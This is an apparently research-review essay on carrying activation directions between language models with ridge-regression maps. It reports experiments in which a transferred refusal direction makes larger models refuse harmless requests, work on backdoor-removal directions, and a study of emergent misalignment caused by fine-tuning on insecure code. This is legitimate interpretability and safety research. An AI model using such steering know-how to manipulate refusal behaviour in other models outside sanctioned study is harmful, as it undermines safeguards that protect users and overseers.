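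## Carrying a finding from one model to another

Researchers can move a direction from a small model into a larger one, though they can't move a circuit. They build the direction in one model, map it into the hidden states of another, and check whether it has the same effect there. This tests geometry, the only respect in Trott's list that the Pythia studies did not resolve.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried findings between 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. Each model served as a source for the ten others, giving 110 ordered pairs.

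### Translating hidden states

The hidden states of two models usually differ in length, and their individual numbers have no shared meaning. To relate them, Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models and recorded each model's hidden state for the last token, at the same relative depth. They then used regression to predict the target's hidden state from the source's:

M(x) = (x − μ_S)W + μ_T, where W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

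Here x is a hidden state in the source, and μ_S and μ_T are the average hidden states in the source and target. X and Y hold the source's and target's hidden states for all the prompts, one prompt per row, with the averages subtracted. The map is fitted by ridge regression, which uses the penalty λ to stop it from fitting noise. The prompts need no labels.

The researchers carried two kinds of direction through these maps:

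- The refusal direction is the average hidden state for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction comes from 50 multiple-choice questions. It is the hidden state for the correct answer minus the average for the wrong ones, averaged over the questions. To answer a new question, the researchers pick the option whose hidden state lies furthest along this direction.

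They tested the correctness direction on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. (They also carried a probe for whether a film review is positive, with similar results.)

Multiplying a direction by W gives its counterpart in the target. Recovery measures how well that counterpart works compared with the target's own direction:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

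E₀ is the result without any direction, E_native is the result with the target model's own direction, and E_carried is the result with the carried direction. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gets 52% of the ARC questions right without a direction and 78% with its own. If a carried direction brought it to 75%, recovery would be (75 − 52)/(78 − 52), or 88%.

### What the map's data leave out

A map can only translate differences that occur in the data it was fitted on. Suppose each hidden state in two models consists of two numbers, and both models use them in the same way, so a perfect map would leave every direction unchanged. The first number depends on the question in the prompt, and the second varies only if the prompt also contains an answer. The source model's correctness direction is (0.6, 0.8).

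Ridge regression keeps a share s / (s + λ) of the direction's component along each axis, where s is the total squared variation in the data along that axis. If the data contain only questions, s might be 99 along the first axis, but it is 0 along the second. With λ = 1, the map keeps 99% of the first component and none of the second, so the carried direction is (0.594, 0), which is 53 degrees off.

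Now the researchers add some prompts with answers, which raises s for the second number to 9. The map keeps 90% of the second component, so the carried direction becomes (0.594, 0.72), less than 3 degrees off. The researchers don't have to label which answers are correct, because fitting the map only requires the second number to vary.

The coverage score expresses how much of a direction survives:

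c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Here δ is the source's direction and ‖δ‖ its length. In the example, c rises from 0.59 to 0.93. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the example κ is exactly 1, and the formula allows an error of up to 54 degrees before the researchers add the answers and 21 degrees afterwards.

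Only experiments can settle whether real models correspond linearly, because the proof doesn't show that they do. The results are fairly encouraging, since a nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variation in the target model's hidden states than a linear one.

### How much transferred

The "ordinary questions" in the table are 5,400 prompts from nine domains. For refusal, the task prompts are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. For correctness, they are the answer options of 200 questions from each dataset. All values are average recovery.

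| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% |
| Control: random source direction, mapped with ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% |

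A negative value means the answers picked using the direction were worse than those the target model picks without one. The controls matter because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does. The controls caused almost no refusals, so the carried refusal direction didn't work merely by disturbing the target.

The ARC column closely resembles the two-number example. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the correctness direction depends on how a model represents an answer. For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough for an average recovery of 102%, although the worst run reached only 44%.

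In one published example, researchers carried a direction from Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.1-70B and asked Llama to name three jobs related to computer programming. When they used ordinary questions to build the map between the models, the direction didn't change Llama's answer. With task prompts in the map, Llama refused, using the same words as when the researchers added Llama's own direction.

The coverage score predicted much of this. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But comparing scores across different kinds of direction is a poor guide to recovery. With ordinary questions, coverage was 0.88 for refusal and only 0.64 for TruthfulQA, yet TruthfulQA had the higher recovery. For refusal, the score alone also can't predict which source model will work best, because that depends on κ as well.

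### Whether the gap in size matters

When the map included task prompts, the size gap between models had almost no effect on how well refusal was recovered. The refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the direction from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. Recovery was also the same within and between model families.

Results on ARC were less uniform. Every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more, while the two smallest, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion, recovered between −25% and 89% depending on the target. Those two models' correctness directions barely improved their own performance on ARC, or made it worse, so there was little to carry over. The same problem arises with circuits when the small model can't do the task.

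A source model for refusal apparently needs to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, but it doesn't need to refuse the harmful ones reliably. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own refusal direction hardly worked, so the researchers excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. With all the task prompts in the map, every refusal run recovered at least 67%, including those that used Mistral's directions to make other models refuse.

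Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the models have corresponding refusal mechanisms. The Mistral result suggests the narrower conclusion that both models separate the same harmful prompts from the same harmless ones. The map supplies the information about the target that transfer needs, because it was fitted on the target's hidden states for both kinds of prompt. A useful control would replace the source model with simple word counts. If a direction built from word counts also made the target refuse, successful transfer would provide little information about the source model.

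*VERS*, a second preprint from November 2026, covers a wider range of sizes within one model family. It describes a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that makes the model reason more briefly and express doubt less often. When mapped to other Qwen3 models, the direction had the same kind of effect at every size tested, up to Qwen3-235B-A22B, though the researchers had to tune its strength separately for each model.

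A single direction was evidently much easier to carry between models than a tool meant to describe any hidden state in words and then rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states kept 63% of the variation in the originals on the small model, but only 33% to 39% on two larger models, where the tool was applied through linear maps.

### Earlier results

In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), three of the researchers had already found that maps between models fail when the subject changes. They fitted maps on 200 questions from one of two reasoning domains and tested them on questions from the other. The maps failed in both directions for all 20 pairs of models. In the new study, the researchers reproduced this failure and offered an explanation. A map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variation in new prompts from that domain, but on other domains it predicted worse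 than a constant guess. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well in each domain as a map fitted on that domain alone, but maps fitted on eight domains failed on the one left out.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) were among the first to carry directions successfully from one model to another. Armstrong and colleagues report that these were directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and that the models had up to 3 billion parameters. Oozeer and colleagues fitted each map on data from the task itself, so their result is consistent with the coverage account but doesn't show what would happen with other data.

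According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that carried directions worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters but less well in smaller ones, which may be a lower limit on size. Their own two smallest targets don't show this for refusal, with recoveries of 97% and 102%, but their two smallest sources do look weak on ARC. Agarwal's evidence is also rather thin. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time across 20 ordered pairs of models, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. Neither kind of direction improved much on the baseline, and the difference between the two kinds wasn't statistically significant.

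The most serious contrary result, and the one closest to code, comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the models often put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. Llama-3.2-1B did so on 72 of 115 prompts, up from 4.

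For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state before fine-tuning from the average after it. Subtracting this direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, the control directions had a much smaller effect. The direction also seems to depend on the kind of code used for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning Qwen the same way on secure code produced no usable direction.

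Syed then mapped the directions between models with ridge regression. Six of the twelve ordered pairs showed clear reductions of 13 to 46 answers. But this time random directions, or directions at right angles to the real one, had about the same effect, so the reductions did not depend on which way the mapped directions pointed.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Syed's controls worked and those of Armstrong and colleagues didn't:

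- Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts, about a fiftieth as many as the ordinary questions alone in the other study, and used the same prompts to measure the effect.
- Syed worked at the last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps predict less well than in the middle.
- Armstrong and colleagues rescaled every carried direction to a set length. Syed's formula keeps whatever length the map produces and gives the controls the same length. If the map makes a direction very long, any vector of that length may disrupt the model.
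- Disruption alone can stop a model from adding stray code, but it's unlikely to make a model politely refuse a harmless request.

The third difference would also explain why random directions had almost no effect within a model but a large effect between models. Syed could test this by shortening the mapped directions to the length of the target model's own directions. Until someone does, the result is a good reason to require random controls in any transfer experiment, but not strong evidence that directions carried from one model to another never work.

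### Maps between models the size of codeparrot-small

None of these studies includes a model as small as codeparrot-small. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) includes models closer to that size. It fits linear maps between Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, between GPT-2 small and medium, and between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

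Each map was tested by running the first half of one model, translating the hidden states and using the other model to finish the prediction. The table shows the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Starts in the smaller, ends in the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
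| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

For the GPT-2 pair, the combination did only as well as the smaller model. The larger model's second half couldn't make up for what the smaller model's first half hadn't computed. In the other two pairs, the combination did worse than either model.

If a small model's hidden states have 768 numbers and a large model's have 1,600, a linear map from the small model to the large one can reach at most 768 of the large model's dimensions. The map can show that something in the small model also exists in the large one, but not what else the large one represents.

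Individual directions carried over better than whole hidden states. Probes built on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model were about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as probes built on that larger model. Directions that make Gemma answer in another language carried over almost completely for some languages and hardly at all for others, so an average recovery can hide directions that barely carried over. For code, a direction for loops might carry over while one for exceptions doesn't.

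### Whether larger models become more alike

The idea behind this work is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. If so, findings should transfer best between large models. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drew on the hypothesis and reported that directions from smaller models can control larger ones.

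Part of the evidence for convergence was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual scores rise with a model's depth and width even when the models aren't more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling which hidden states belong together to see how high a score can get by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the inputs most similar to a given one still tended to be the same in two models, even though the distances between them differed.

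A `while` loop could have mostly the same ten nearest neighbours in two models, even if loops are close to conditionals in one model and far from them in the other. Matching neighbours therefore don't guarantee that a direction from "conditional" to "loop" will carry over, because the direction depends on the wider layout.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about convergence partly because they use different criteria for it. Even models' agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours falls as the set of inputs grows. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the measure, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger set and are harder to match.

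The models that Armstrong and colleagues compared were similar overall, scoring 0.84 at middle depth on centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity. Shuffling reduced the score to 0.01, so chance explains very little of it. But the high score doesn't show that similarity grows with model size, and the models were also similar in layers where a map fitted on the wrong prompts failed completely. Shared geometry makes a transfer possible, but researchers still have to test each finding.

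### What this means for code models

The results don't apply directly to CodeQ's findings. Python problems were among the nine domains of ordinary questions, but none of the directions concerned code, and the smallest model has about nine times as many parameters as codeparrot-small. The weak ARC results for the smallest source models suggest that models below that size may be even worse sources, at least for anything they do badly.

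The researchers also had to exclude targets whose own direction didn't work, because recovery divides by the effect of that direction and the ratio is meaningless when the effect is close to zero. The averages therefore describe transfer only to targets that already have a working direction, so they don't show how often a larger model lacks one. For ARC, the excluded targets were the two smallest models.

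A more basic obstacle is that CodeQ's main result is a count of which tokens appear in rationales. W applies to vectors in a model's hidden-state space, so it can't be applied to a count. Two models could also share every direction and still have different rationales, for example because one gives more weight to a shared direction.

Researchers could, however, test a related claim about program logic by building a direction in codeparrot-small that separates code ending in `if x > 0:` from code ending in `if x <= 0:`. They could then map it into the 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot and see whether adding it makes the larger model write the other branch. The unlabelled data used to fit the map would have to include code that stops right after a condition. A map fitted only on complete functions might miss the direction, as the map fitted on questions without answers did. The experiment could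 fail at the first step if codeparrot-small has no direction that changes which branch it writes.

Even a successful transfer saves less work than it seems to. Fitting the map requires the hidden states of both models, so researchers cannot carry a direction into a closed model. In an open model, they can often build the direction directly. A refusal direction built in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the carried one. Carrying a direction is most useful when labels are scarce. On ARC, a direction carried with 200 unlabelled questions was about as useful as 25 labelled ones. For code, labels are often easy to get, because running a program's tests shows whether it works.
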